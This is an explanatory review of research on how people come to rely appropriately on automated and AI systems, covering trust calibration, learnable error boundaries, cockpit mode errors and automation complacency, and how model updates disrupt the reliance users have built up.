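# Explanation, predictability and system updates: what keeps reliance on automation appropriate over time

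## When is reliance on an automated system appropriate?

Appropriate reliance on an automated system means following its output when the output is right and overruling it when the output is wrong. The idea comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Researchers in machine learning and human-computer interaction have since applied it to systems that advise doctors, judges and loan officers. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define automation as any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. That definition covers both an autopilot and a program that flags patients who are likely to return to hospital.

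No automated system is right every time, so users have to learn where it fails. They learn this mostly from experience with a particular version. When developers retrain or replace the system, the new version may be more accurate on average but fail on cases where the old one was dependable, and users who go by their experience will trust it on those cases. Research on explanation methods, interpretable models and adaptive automation has looked for ways to keep reliance appropriate through such changes.

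### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help one achieve one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose something. In their model, which is taken from social psychology, beliefs about the system shape trust, trust feeds an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust does not always lead to reliance, since an operator may trust a controller but lack the time to switch it on. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the reverse case, in which a client does not trust the bank's adviser but takes the advice anyway because it still looks like the best option. Self-confidence also matters, as operators who trust the system little and themselves a lot tend to take manual control. High trust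 scores on a questionnaire therefore don't establish that users rely on the system, let alone that they rely on it in the right cases.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described two ways in which reliance goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance: people fail to monitor the automation, or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of the automation. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills, where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided. For a single decision, overreliance means following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right.

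Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse largely to false alarms, which often arise because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of normal checks. About ten of every eleven alarms are then false. Operators who learn from experience to ignore the alarm are acting understandably, but they will miss the real fault. If an engineer later changes the threshold, what they learned about the alarm will be out of date. "Update" should therefore mean any change to a deployed system that can alter its outputs, from a new threshold to a new model.

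### How well trust fits the system

Lee and See describe how well trust fits a system's capability in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. For example, a radiologist might use a program that reads X-rays and is strong on fractures but weak on early tumours. Calibration is the match between how much the radiologist trusts the program and how well it performs. Trust that exceeds the program's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A radiologist with poor resolution would trust a program that is right 95% of the time barely more than one that is right 70% of the time. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions of the program or to its capability at a particular time. With high functional specificity, the radiologist accepts the fracture readings and double-checks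 the tumour readings. With high temporal specificity, the radiologist's trust changes soon after the program's capability does.

Updates make temporal specificity hardest to maintain, because trust takes time to adjust. Lee and See report a time-series analysis of process-control experiments in which a fault's effect on trust followed an exponential curve. The largest effect was immediate, and the rest was spread over time. The model accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in the operators' reliance. Trust can take even longer to respond to improvements. Operators who have switched to manual control often cannot see how the automation now behaves, so they may never find out that an update fixed it. This may be one reason trust does not fully recover after a system improves.

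People also trust systems on different grounds. Lee and See sort these into performance (what the system does, including its track record), process (how its algorithms work and whether they suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). New users may have read about a system's purpose without having seen it perform, so they often start with faith in the design and learn about its performance and process later. Trust based on one ground is more fragile than trust based on several. Retraining can change a system's performance and process without changing its purpose, and a user who knew only its track record then has little basis for trusting it.

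### Knowing where a system fails

To decide whether to rely on a system in a particular case, a user needs more than a general level of trust. The user needs a mental model, meaning a set of working beliefs about what the system does and where it fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) formalize this in *Beyond Accuracy*. Let *h* be a model that recommends an action *h(x)* for an input *x*. Its error boundary is a function *f* that is true for inputs where the recommendation is correct and false otherwise. The user's mental model is a function *m* that is true for inputs where the user trusts the recommendation and false otherwise. Overreliance happens where *m* is true and *f* is false, and underreliance where *m* is false and *f* is true. The two functions may use different information. For example, a doctor may know that a patient skips prescribed medicine even though the electronic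 record does not show it.

Bansal and colleagues tested which error boundaries people can learn by having online workers inspect objects on a simulated assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers gained 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the right answer computed, for no gain or loss. The researchers generated the right answers at random, so workers could score high only by learning when Marvin erred. Workers scored higher when Marvin's errors followed one rule (such as red squares) than when they followed two (red squares and small circles), and scores generally fell as the objects had more features.

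Workers could also cope when Marvin erred on only some of the objects that fitted the rule. But when Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that did not, the share of correct choices stayed near 50%. The payoffs may explain part of that result, because accepting advice on an object outside the rule then earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so workers lost very little by ignoring Marvin. The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers as spam, which probably makes learning look easier than it was. Still, advisers of equal accuracy led to different scores depending on how their errors were distributed.

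Accuracy, reliability and predictability are different properties. Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right. Reliability, in a narrow sense, is whether the system performs the same way when someone repeats a task or slightly changes the conditions. Predictability is how well a user can anticipate the system's behaviour. A program can always return the same answer to the same input and still be unpredictable to its users, if the boundary between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong is too intricate for anyone to learn.

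Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability separately from accuracy in AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks and ran each task five times. Their consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, but only 0.36 if it succeeds in four. Newer models were substantially more accurate than older ones but only slightly more reliable overall.

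Rabanser and colleagues treat predictability as one component of reliability and measure it by comparing an agent's stated confidence with its results. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) defines predictability the same way. A well-calibrated confidence score can help a user decide when to check the output, but it does not measure whether the user could have predicted a failure.

Older studies with human operators suggest that trust and reliance depend a good deal on whether people can predict a system's faults. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large fault of constant size, and that people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Knowing about a fault can also let people work around it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes simulated battles in which experimenters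 had planted failures in an AI. In one, the AI stopped attacking whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of Marines. Participants who understood the trigger could draw the enemy out of that quadrant and keep using the AI. Both works suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better to work with, though they offer this as a possibility to investigate, not a measured result.

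### Measuring appropriate reliance

If a system's errors are random, nobody can learn them. As Schemmer and colleagues point out, the user should then always follow a system that is better than they are on average, and never follow one that is worse. Judging case by case pays only where errors have a pattern. For that situation they propose a measure that requires two decisions from the user, one before seeing the advice and one after. They leave out every case in which the first decision and the advice agree, because agreement gives no way of telling whether the user relied on the system or on their own judgement. Two ratios describe the disagreements:

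- Relative AI reliance is the number of times the user switches to correct advice, divided by the number of cases in which the user was wrong at first and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the number of times the user resists wrong advice, divided by the number of cases in which the user was right at first and the advice was wrong.

Suppose a user starts out wrong and gets correct advice in 20 cases, and switches to the correct answer in 15 of them. Their relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 0.75. In 10 other cases, the user starts out right, gets wrong advice and rejects it 4 times, so their relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. They have underrelied five times and overrelied six times. The user can somewhat tell good advice from bad, since they switch in 75% of cases when the advice is right and 60% when it is wrong. But they end up correct in 19 of the 30 disagreements,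 and would have been correct in 20 if they had always followed the system.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They selected the reviews so that the AI's advice was wrong half the time. Without explanations, relative AI reliance averaged 0.30 and relative self-reliance 0.72, so most people stuck to their first answer. Highlighting the words that drove the AI's prediction raised relative AI reliance to 0.39, which was borderline significant (*p* = 0.05), while self-reliance barely changed. People were still not significantly more accurate with the advice than without it. They received no feedback after two practice reviews, so the figures reflect reliance on an unfamiliar system. Testing whether an update disrupts reliance that users have built up over time would require measuring both ratios before and after the update.

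### Explanations and interpretable models

Highlighted words are one kind of post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. They come from feature importance, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the bank would have granted the loan if the applicant had earned 300 euros more a month. An interpretable model needs no separate account because a person can follow it from input to output, as with a risk score that adds points for age and blood pressure. All of these offer information about process, in Lee and See's sense. Bansal and colleagues caution that an explanation may describe how a system works without making clear when it will fail, and that reading it can take as long as doing the task.

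### Why deployed models change

Developers often update a model because its performance has slipped. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) attributes this decline to dataset shift, a mismatch between a model's training data and the data it now receives. For example, a hospital may replace its records software, so the same facts arrive in a different format. Wealthier residents may move into the neighbourhood and bring a different pattern of illness. A celebrity may announce a rare diagnosis, prompting far more people to come in and ask about it.

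Under conventional updating, developers retrain the model when a user's complaint or an occasional audit reveals a problem. Dynamic updating adds constant monitoring of performance, but each update is still a separate operation. Continuous updating feeds new data into the model all the time, to improve it as well as maintain it. Because a separate update has a date, someone can announce it to users, but a steady stream of small changes offers no obvious moment to do so.

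An updated system may also be wrong where it differs from the old version. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. If hospitals update their copies separately, two sites can give conflicting diagnoses on the same day. If the doctor cannot tell why the output changed, this is an example of what Hatherley calls update opacity. Developers can measure part of the disruption with a compatibility score, which is the percentage of the old model's correct cases that the updated model also gets right. Adaptive automation, which changes its own level of control during use, creates a related hazard even without an update. Operators can lose track of what the system is currently doing, which is called mode confusion.

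### The claim under examination

According to *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), users build a mental model of a system's competence over many interactions, and developers should keep updates compatible with what those users expect. The wider claim is that people can rely appropriately on a system only if they can predict where it fails, which requires explanations or an interpretable model, and that their reliance stays appropriate only if someone clearly tells them about changes that affect it.

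The claim that reliance is appropriate only when a system explains its outputs and signals its updates is demanding because it makes both conditions necessary. It would be evidence against the need for explanation if people relied well on an unexplained system by using its track record or a displayed confidence level, or if explanations made users more willing to accept right and wrong outputs alike. Signalling would be unnecessary if users quickly readjusted on their own after an update, and of little use if they ignored the notices.

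## What did research on adaptive automation find about systems that change their own behaviour?

Human factors researchers were proposing adaptive automation for cockpits by the late 1980s. Their work is relevant to updates because the operator of an adaptive system also has to rely on a system that may no longer behave as it did a few minutes ago.

### How adaptive automation works

Fixed automation can leave pilots less aware of what the aircraft is doing and less able to take back manual control. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe adaptive automation as an attempt to reduce these problems while keeping automation's benefits. The system automates a task when demands on the pilot are high and returns it to the pilot when demands fall. In theory this evens out the workload, maintains the pilot's skills and keeps the pilot involved.

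The process starts with a trigger, which can be of several kinds:

- a critical event, such as an engine fire, for which the designers have specified a response in advance
- the operator's performance, for example when steering errors pass a set limit
- physiological signals, such as heart rate or brain activity, that suggest the operator is overloaded
- a workload model, which estimates beforehand which phases of the job will be demanding

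Operators can foresee some of these changes more easily than others. A pilot who knows that the system takes over fuel management during every approach can plan for it. Hardly anyone can tell when their heart rate is about to cross a threshold, so a change triggered that way is likely to surprise them.

Once triggered, the system changes either which tasks it handles or how much control it has within a task. It might take over fuel management completely, or it might go from recommending a fuel transfer to carrying one out. Parasuraman and colleagues also distinguish systems by how often they switch. Short-cycle adaptive automation moves a function between manual and automatic control frequently, while long-cycle adaptive automation keeps it automatic for long periods with brief manual spells in between.

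Designers must also decide who has authority over the change. The system may make the change on its own, make it unless the operator objects in time, or propose it and wait for consent. In adaptable automation, by contrast, the operator makes the change and so knows it is coming, but has to find time to make it, often when busiest.

### Mode errors in the cockpit

On airliners, researchers could study automation that changes its own behaviour in daily use. "Glass cockpits", which replace many dials with computer displays, include a flight management system that can fly most of a route. This system changes its own mode, the setting that determines what it controls and how it interprets the pilot's inputs. It is not adaptive in the narrow sense, because it does not measure the pilot's workload. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the current one. An automation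 surprise occurs when the system does something its operator did not expect.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied problems with automatic mode changes on the Boeing 737-300. Pilots can select modes themselves, but the system also switches modes when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or when this is needed to keep it within safe limits. For example, if a pilot requests a climb so steep that the airspeed leaves its target range, the system abandons the requested climb rate and enters a mode that protects the airspeed. The aircraft's vertical speed can then change dramatically without further input from the pilots.

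Sarter and Woods sent a survey to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. About two thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. The pilots also described particular incidents. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. In 25 others, pilots could not picture the descent path the computer had calculated, so they sometimes could not anticipate or understand what the aircraft did. Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those who had been surprised had more reason to answer, so the survey is a poor guide to how common these problems were. It is more useful as a record of the kinds of problem that occurred.

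A further 54 reports, unrelated to modes, involved entries that the software rejected. Three slightly different versions were in use during the survey, and they did not all accept the same format for an altitude restriction. Pilots were often short of time when this happened, and the "Invalid Entry" message did not help them find the right format. In some cases this contributed to the aircraft breaking an altitude limit. The problem could occur even if every version worked correctly, because a format that a pilot had learned on one did not always work on another.

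The researchers then watched ten crews who were training to fly the aircraft. The crews soon learned the standard procedures, largely by following recipes, but many still had trouble with unusual situations in their last sessions. To examine those situations more closely, Sarter and Woods had 20 pilots fly a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience of the 737-300 on airline routes, averaging about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits, and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six of the 20 had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing a route. Far more had difficulty predicting or managing the system's modes:

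| Situation | What the pilot needed to know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots | The automatic throttle must be disconnected | 4 of 20 included this without prompting |
| Monitoring the takeoff | Which two mode indications will appear | 5 of 20 expected both |
| Preparing to break off a landing | The altitude at which the go-around mode becomes available | 5 of 20 knew it |
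| Leaving the automatic approach mode | Three methods that work | 3 of 20 knew all three, and 7 knew none |

The takeoff question shows how a gap in a pilot's mental model could become dangerous. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle drives the engines towards takeoff power. If the pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the automatic throttle, it will push them forward again while the pilot is trying to stop. Sixteen pilots did not mention disconnecting it. They were only describing what they would do, so some might have reacted to the moving levers in a real aircraft. But one of the four who gave the right answer did not know why the step mattered and thought it was standard procedure.

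The researchers also cut off the glideslope signal, a radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope pointer and guidance bars disappeared from the main display, while a warning flag appeared only on a standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the main display. Removing information therefore seems to be a poor way to alert people to a change.

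Letting the user make the changes did not prevent mode errors either. At least once, five of the six trainees entered a new target but forgot to activate a mode that would pursue it. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots did this, once each. Experienced pilots also used simpler modes more often when they were busy at low altitude. For example, 93% of them chose a simple mode to intercept a radio course soon after takeoff, compared with 17% of the trainees. Sarter and Woods note that these modes need less attention and tend to respond only to direct commands, without starting a sequence of actions on their own. Experience seems to have taught pilots when to use less automation so that the system's behaviour was easier to follow.

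### How a missed mode change led to a crash

In 1990 an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. Sarter and Woods use the accident to show how an automatic mode change can alter the effect of a pilot's next action:

1. The aircraft came within 200 feet of the altitude the crew had set, and the automation entered its altitude acquisition mode.
2. The pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was in altitude acquisition, this activated another mode, called open descent.
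3. In open descent, the engines went to idle and the automation controlled speed by adjusting the aircraft's pitch. To hold the selected speed without power, it had to descend very fast, and it ignored the altitude limits programmed earlier.
4. The crew discovered what had happened about 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft was so close to the earlier target altitude, and so would have had no reason to expect a mode change or check the display for one. Nobody can confirm what he believed, but the explanation fits how pilots use these displays. The aircraft's behaviour changes slowly for much of a flight, so pilots do not watch the mode indications all the time. They look when they expect a change, so they can miss an unexpected one even though the display shows it.

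*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to three factors: mistaking which mode is active, not understanding what it does, and having difficulty predicting the system's behaviour. It also counts four airline accidents involving these problems. At sea, a mistake may take much longer to come to light. *On Your Watch Automation on the Bridge* reconstructs the grounding of the Royal Majesty from the crew's point of view and argues that automation can delay the consequences of an error, and therefore the chance to detect it.

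### Poor feedback or too much adaptation?

Norman (1990) argues in *The "problem" of automation* that the trouble comes from poor feedback and interaction, not from how much engineers have automated. The automation of his day could take over work from people, but it could not handle every abnormality or give the running commentary that human colleagues routinely give each other. A co-pilot who had to keep steering left to hold a straight course would probably mention it, whereas an autopilot can make the same correction silently until it reaches its limit. The crew then takes over an aircraft in trouble without knowing why. Norman recommends making automation either less intelligent or more intelligent, and having it provide continual feedback.

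If Norman is right, a system may change its behaviour as long as it keeps its operators informed. But in 1994 Charles Billings and David Woods warned that adaptation itself makes automation less predictable. Pilots already have to keep track of the aircraft, the weather and other traffic. If the automation also changes in response to their workload, they have to track those changes too, which depend partly on an estimate of their own state that they cannot see. An adaptive system could add to the work of the busy pilots it was meant to help.

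In 2004 Gary Klein, Woods and colleagues extended the argument from cockpits to any joint work between people and machines. Those working together plan their actions around what they expect the others to do, so each has to be reasonably predictable to the rest. The more readily a machine adapts to its user, the harder it may be for the user to adapt to it. Two people who meet in a corridor have a similar problem when each tries to make way and both step in the same direction. They would get past sooner if one of them kept to a straight line.

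The disagreement is about how much a signal can do. A loud warning of the switch to open descent might have saved the aircraft at Bangalore, and to that extent the accident supports Norman. But a pilot preparing an approach is planning several minutes ahead, and a warning at the moment of change comes too late for that. The pilot needs to know what the automation will do when the aircraft reaches a certain height or speed, and can't work that out from feedback about the current mode without also understanding when the mode will change.

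The cockpit studies give both sides some support. Sarter's later review of about twenty years of research, *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, lists poor feedback and inadequate mental models among the main contributors to mode errors. The two are connected, because pilots who cannot see what the automation is doing have little chance of correcting their beliefs about it. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant in the simulator study admitted afterwards.

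Sarter and Woods suggested, but did not test, several ways to reduce the problem. Designers could provide fewer modes, or announce changes by sound or touch, since pilots' eyes are often fully occupied. A display could show what the automation has recently done and what it will do next, although the predictions would have to allow for events that have not yet happened. Sarter and Woods were doubtful about requiring everyone's consent to each change, because the checking would take up the time that automation is meant to save.

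### Experiments in which adaptive automation helped

People might still work well with a system designed to adapt. In the first of two experiments, Parasuraman and colleagues gave 24 young adults a simplified flight simulation with three simultaneous tasks. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, watch four gauges for abnormal readings, and pump fuel between tanks. Each person did all three tasks by hand for ten minutes. The computer then took over one task for ten minutes, after which the person did all three by hand for another ten. Participants went through this cycle four times. A control group did all three tasks by hand throughout.

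People performed better on the remaining tasks during the automated periods. They tracked the target more accurately when the computer handled the gauges or the fuel (*p* < 0.02), and they responded faster to abnormal gauges when the computer handled tracking or fuel (*p* < 0.05). Fuel management also improved, but not significantly, because performance varied widely between people. The researchers found no lasting loss of performance after the computer handed a task back.

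However, the experiment provides little evidence about adaptation itself. It compared intermittent automation with no automation and had no group whose automation stayed on throughout, so the improvement may simply reflect having two tasks to do instead of three. The benefit also shrank with practice. The computer changed on a fixed ten-minute schedule, regardless of the participant's workload, which made the changes about as predictable as possible. The results are therefore compatible with Billings and Woods's warning about changes that operators cannot anticipate.

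### Does constant reliability make people complacent?

The second experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the idea that systems should stay the same. Another 24 people used the same simulation, but this time the computer monitored the gauges throughout and corrected most malfunctions itself. Participants had to track, manage fuel and step in when the computer missed a malfunction. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. In every block, the computer caught 14 of them (87.5%) for some participants and 9 (56.25%) for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates from block to block.

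The researchers expected constant reliability to make people complacent. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that this view hardens if they keep encountering it in the same form. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in every later block, as expected, the people with variable automation caught significantly more of the computer's misses. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the other group's stayed low.

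In the last 20 minutes, the computer detected no malfunctions. The constant group then improved but still did worse than the variable group. Someone who has worked with a steady system for a long time may therefore find it harder to notice when it changes.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, report the same pattern from two experiments with 40 people in all. The difference between constant and variable reliability appeared after about 20 minutes under automation. But when watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability was constant. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* likewise finds that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Steady automation therefore seems to affect which task people neglect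 when they cannot watch everything, rather than simply dulling their vigilance.

The size of the effect on safety also depends on whether one counts only the malfunctions the person detects or includes those the computer catches. Over two blocks of variable automation, the computer catches 23 of 32 malfunctions, and a person who detects 80% of the other nine brings the total to about 30. At its constant higher level, the computer catches 28 on its own, and the person needs to detect only a little over half of the remaining four to match that total. Making a good system less reliable half the time to keep its users alert would therefore be hard to justify. Parasuraman and colleagues found better combined performance with variable automation, especially after the computer failed completely, but they compared it with the high and low constant groups taken together.

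The result does not refute the demand for predictability, because the constant system was not more predictable in the sense that matters for appropriate reliance. Its overall failure rate stayed the same, but knowing that a computer misses two malfunctions in 16 would not help a participant predict which two. Malfunctions came at unpredictable intervals, neither group had an error boundary to learn, and the published description gives no pattern by which participants could have told which malfunctions the computer would miss.

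The display made matters worse, because a green "OK" light stayed on even when the computer missed a malfunction. Norman criticised this kind of inadequate feedback, and we cannot tell from the experiment whether people would have become complacent with an accurate indicator. But both groups saw the same light, so it does not explain why one did better than the other.

The experiment does undermine a weaker claim, that people will keep relying appropriately on a system if its performance never varies. In a later essay on self-driving cars, Norman argues that automation is most dangerous when it does nearly the whole job, because its supervisors learn to expect it to keep working. Users may therefore pay too little attention even if a developer avoids disruptive updates. They may have a greater need for a clear signal when an update does come, because they have stopped looking for changes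 themselves.

Temporarily handing a task back to people may keep them alert without making the automation unreliable. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy ran a similar simulation in which the computer again watched the instruments. Partway through, one group did that task by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly got the task back. Both groups later caught more of the computer's failures than people whose automation had stayed on throughout. This is better evidence for adaptive automation than the 1992 comparison, because the control group had automation too. This kind of change is also easy to make obvious, since people have to be told when a task is theirs.

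## What happens to people's decisions when a model is updated?

People may not notice when the model behind a recommendation is replaced, because the screen can look the same as before. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* gives the example of a hospital system that predicts whether patients will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. A doctor uses the predictions to decide which patients to place in a support programme, which is costly but makes readmission less likely. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate but makes new errors on elderly patients. The doctor does not know about these errors, so she may make wrong decisions about those patients.

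Suppose a doctor uses a model's predictions for 1,000 patients, checking those for younger patients herself and accepting those for elderly patients without checking. The old model makes 50 errors, all on younger patients, and she catches them. The new model makes only 20 errors, but they are all on elderly patients, so she misses them. The update raises the doctor's errors from none to 20, even though the model itself makes fewer.

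The harm depends on where the new errors fall. If the doctor had already been overruling the system on elderly patients, the same update would not have harmed her. The researchers call an update locally compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the old one was right and the user trusted it. The compatibility score is cruder because it counts every case the old model got right, whether or not the user trusted it. The same update can therefore have the same score for two doctors but harm only one of them.

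### An update halfway through a game

The researchers tested the effect of updates with the assembly-line game, in which online workers decide whether an object is defective by accepting Marvin's advice or having the right answer computed. Workers can see features such as the object's colour, shape and size but not its contents, whereas Marvin has access to everything. After each decision, the game shows what the worker has gained or lost.

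In this experiment workers judged 150 objects. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, and an update at the 75th object raised this to 85%. The researchers compared three kinds of update:

- **Same error boundary:** Marvin became more accurate, but the boundary did not move.
- **Compatible:** Marvin made no new errors. If it had been wrong about blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares.
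- **Incompatible:** Marvin was now wrong about some objects that it used to get right.

Workers scored higher with compatible updates than with no update. With the incompatible update, they scored lower than with the original Marvin, even though the updated version was more accurate.

The researchers' explanation is that these workers had to learn a new error boundary. The design rules out differences in accuracy or in the number of features as explanations, because Marvin was equally accurate after both kinds of update and its error boundary went from two features to three in both cases. The timing also fits the researchers' explanation. Scores levelled off once workers had learned the first boundary, and Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), a summary of the research for general readers, shows performance deteriorating after the incompatible update at object 75 and later stabilising.

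*Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) describes how one worker learned Marvin's error boundary in the same game, without an update. Her Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to overrule Marvin on small red circles. She then lost money on small blue circles until she learned to overrule him on those too. She later got another small red circle wrong, and only then seems to have worked out that colour was irrelevant. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45. After an incompatible update, users have to go through this kind of trial and error again, which is harder because they already have a rule that used to work.

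Workers got feedback after every object, and the researchers mention no announcement that Marvin had changed. The experiment therefore shows how people cope with an apparently unannounced update when they learn of each mistake immediately. The doctor would have to wait up to 30 days to see whether a patient came back. If she put the patient on the support programme and he stayed well, she could not tell whether the prediction had been wrong or the programme had worked. Relearning could take her much longer than it took the workers. But she knows medicine and might notice that a prediction looks odd, whereas the researchers made sure that no player could become an expert at the game.

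### What old habits cost

The calculation below uses the game's payoffs, not experimental results, to show how much an incompatible update could cost. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one costs 16. Before the update, a worker who knows the error boundary accepts Marvin's 80 correct recommendations in every 100 and has the other 20 answers computed. Suppose the update raises Marvin's accuracy to 85% but puts all 15 remaining errors among the 80 objects that the worker trusts.

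| What the worker does | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Marvin, knows the boundary | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| New Marvin, keeps the old habits | 65 | 15 | $0.20 |
| New Marvin, accepts everything | 85 | 15 | $1.00 |
| New Marvin, avoids the new errors only | 65 | 0 | $2.60 |
| New Marvin, has fully relearned the boundary | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |

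A worker who keeps their old habits after the update loses nearly all the benefit they used to get from knowing where the model made mistakes. They would do better to forget what they had learned and accept every recommendation.

The fourth row shows that a worker who learns to avoid the new errors still earns less than before the update if they go on having answers computed for the 20 objects on which they used to overrule Marvin. Marvin is now right about those objects, but this improvement is harder to discover than the new errors, which cost the worker money, because computing an answer pays nothing whether Marvin was right or wrong.

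A worker who has fully relearned the boundary earns 0.2 cents more per object than with the old Marvin, but one who still judges by the old habits earns 3 cents less. It therefore takes 15 objects judged after full relearning to make up for one judged by the old habits. With 75 objects left to play, the worker would have to relearn the boundary within about the first four to come out ahead. An experiment of this length is therefore likely to show the loss from an incompatible update and miss the benefit. Somebody who will use the system for years might still be better off with the update.

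These figures depend heavily on the penalty for mistakes, which the researchers set high to imitate high-stakes work. If accepting a wrong recommendation cost 4 cents instead of 16, a worker who kept the old habits would still earn $2.00 per 100 objects. The example is also a worst case, because all of the new model's errors fall on objects for which the worker trusts its recommendation.

The new Marvin is right about 65 of the 80 objects that the old one got right, a compatibility score of 81%. That is higher than the average scores of 40% to 76% that the researchers found when they retrained ordinary models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults. They trained the first version of each model on 200 examples and the second on 5,000, probably a bigger jump than in most routine updates. The low scores still show that retraining for accuracy alone can introduce many new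 errors, and the researchers propose a training method that penalises such errors.

### Do people notice that the model has changed?

Marvin's new errors showed up at once as losses. Often users get no such signal and have to judge from the outputs whether anything has changed. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested how well people can do this. They asked 252 people recruited online to use software that finds similar faces to identify portraits from the American Civil War. Each person ran eight searches, and each search used one of two Microsoft facial recognition models, released in 2017 and 2021, chosen at random.

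On average, the older model returned 378 candidates and the newer one 20. The newer model also found 76% of the correct matches, compared with 54% for the older one. Nobody told participants which model they were using, but after every search except the first they had to say whether the model was the same as before.

Participants were right 48.87% of the time, about what they would have scored by guessing. They reported a change in 57% of cases where the model had changed and in 62% of cases where it had not. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that people were better at recognising a change than at recognising that nothing had changed. A simpler reading is that participants could not tell the difference and leaned towards answering "different". Someone who answered "different" 60% of the time without looking at the results would have scored about the same.

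The comparison screen showed how many results each search had returned and how long it had taken. Neither had a significant effect on whether participants thought the model had changed, even though the researchers had slowed some searches by several seconds to see if anyone would use the delay as a clue. Participants went mainly by how accurate the results seemed. They rated the newer model as more accurate overall, so they could apparently recognise better results without realising that they came from a different model. Some participants thought the model had changed when it had not, including one who decided that it was now taking ethnic features into account.

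The task was hard partly because nearly every search used a new portrait, and differences between portraits could hide differences between the models. Eight searches were also too few for participants to become familiar with either model, and the interface, as described, did not tell them whether the matches they had chosen were correct. Regular users might do better, although they would not have the advantage of being asked repeatedly whether the model had changed.

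If users cannot tell an update from ordinary variation, they don't know how to interpret a surprising error. It may be a one-off, in which case they should carry on as before, or it may mean that the error boundary has moved.

### How trust changes after errors

People adjust their trust in a system when they see it fail, though not always in a way that improves their decisions. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that people who learned the outcomes came to trust an accurate system more over time. But when they had followed the AI and would have done better on their own, they trusted it less on the next task and made larger errors. This analysis was exploratory, so the finding needs confirming. If it holds up, people tend to underrely on a system for a while after its advice makes their results worse, even if it still does better than they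 do on average.

Some of the loss of trust can last. According to *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), as few as five predictions with misleading confidence levels can reduce trust over later interactions, and confident but wrong predictions are especially damaging. However, when the misleading predictions concerned one type of input, people lowered their trust for that type. This is encouraging for updates, since the doctor would similarly need to stop trusting the new model on elderly patients but keep using it for the rest. Even so, an update that fixes a fault may not restore the trust lost because of it.

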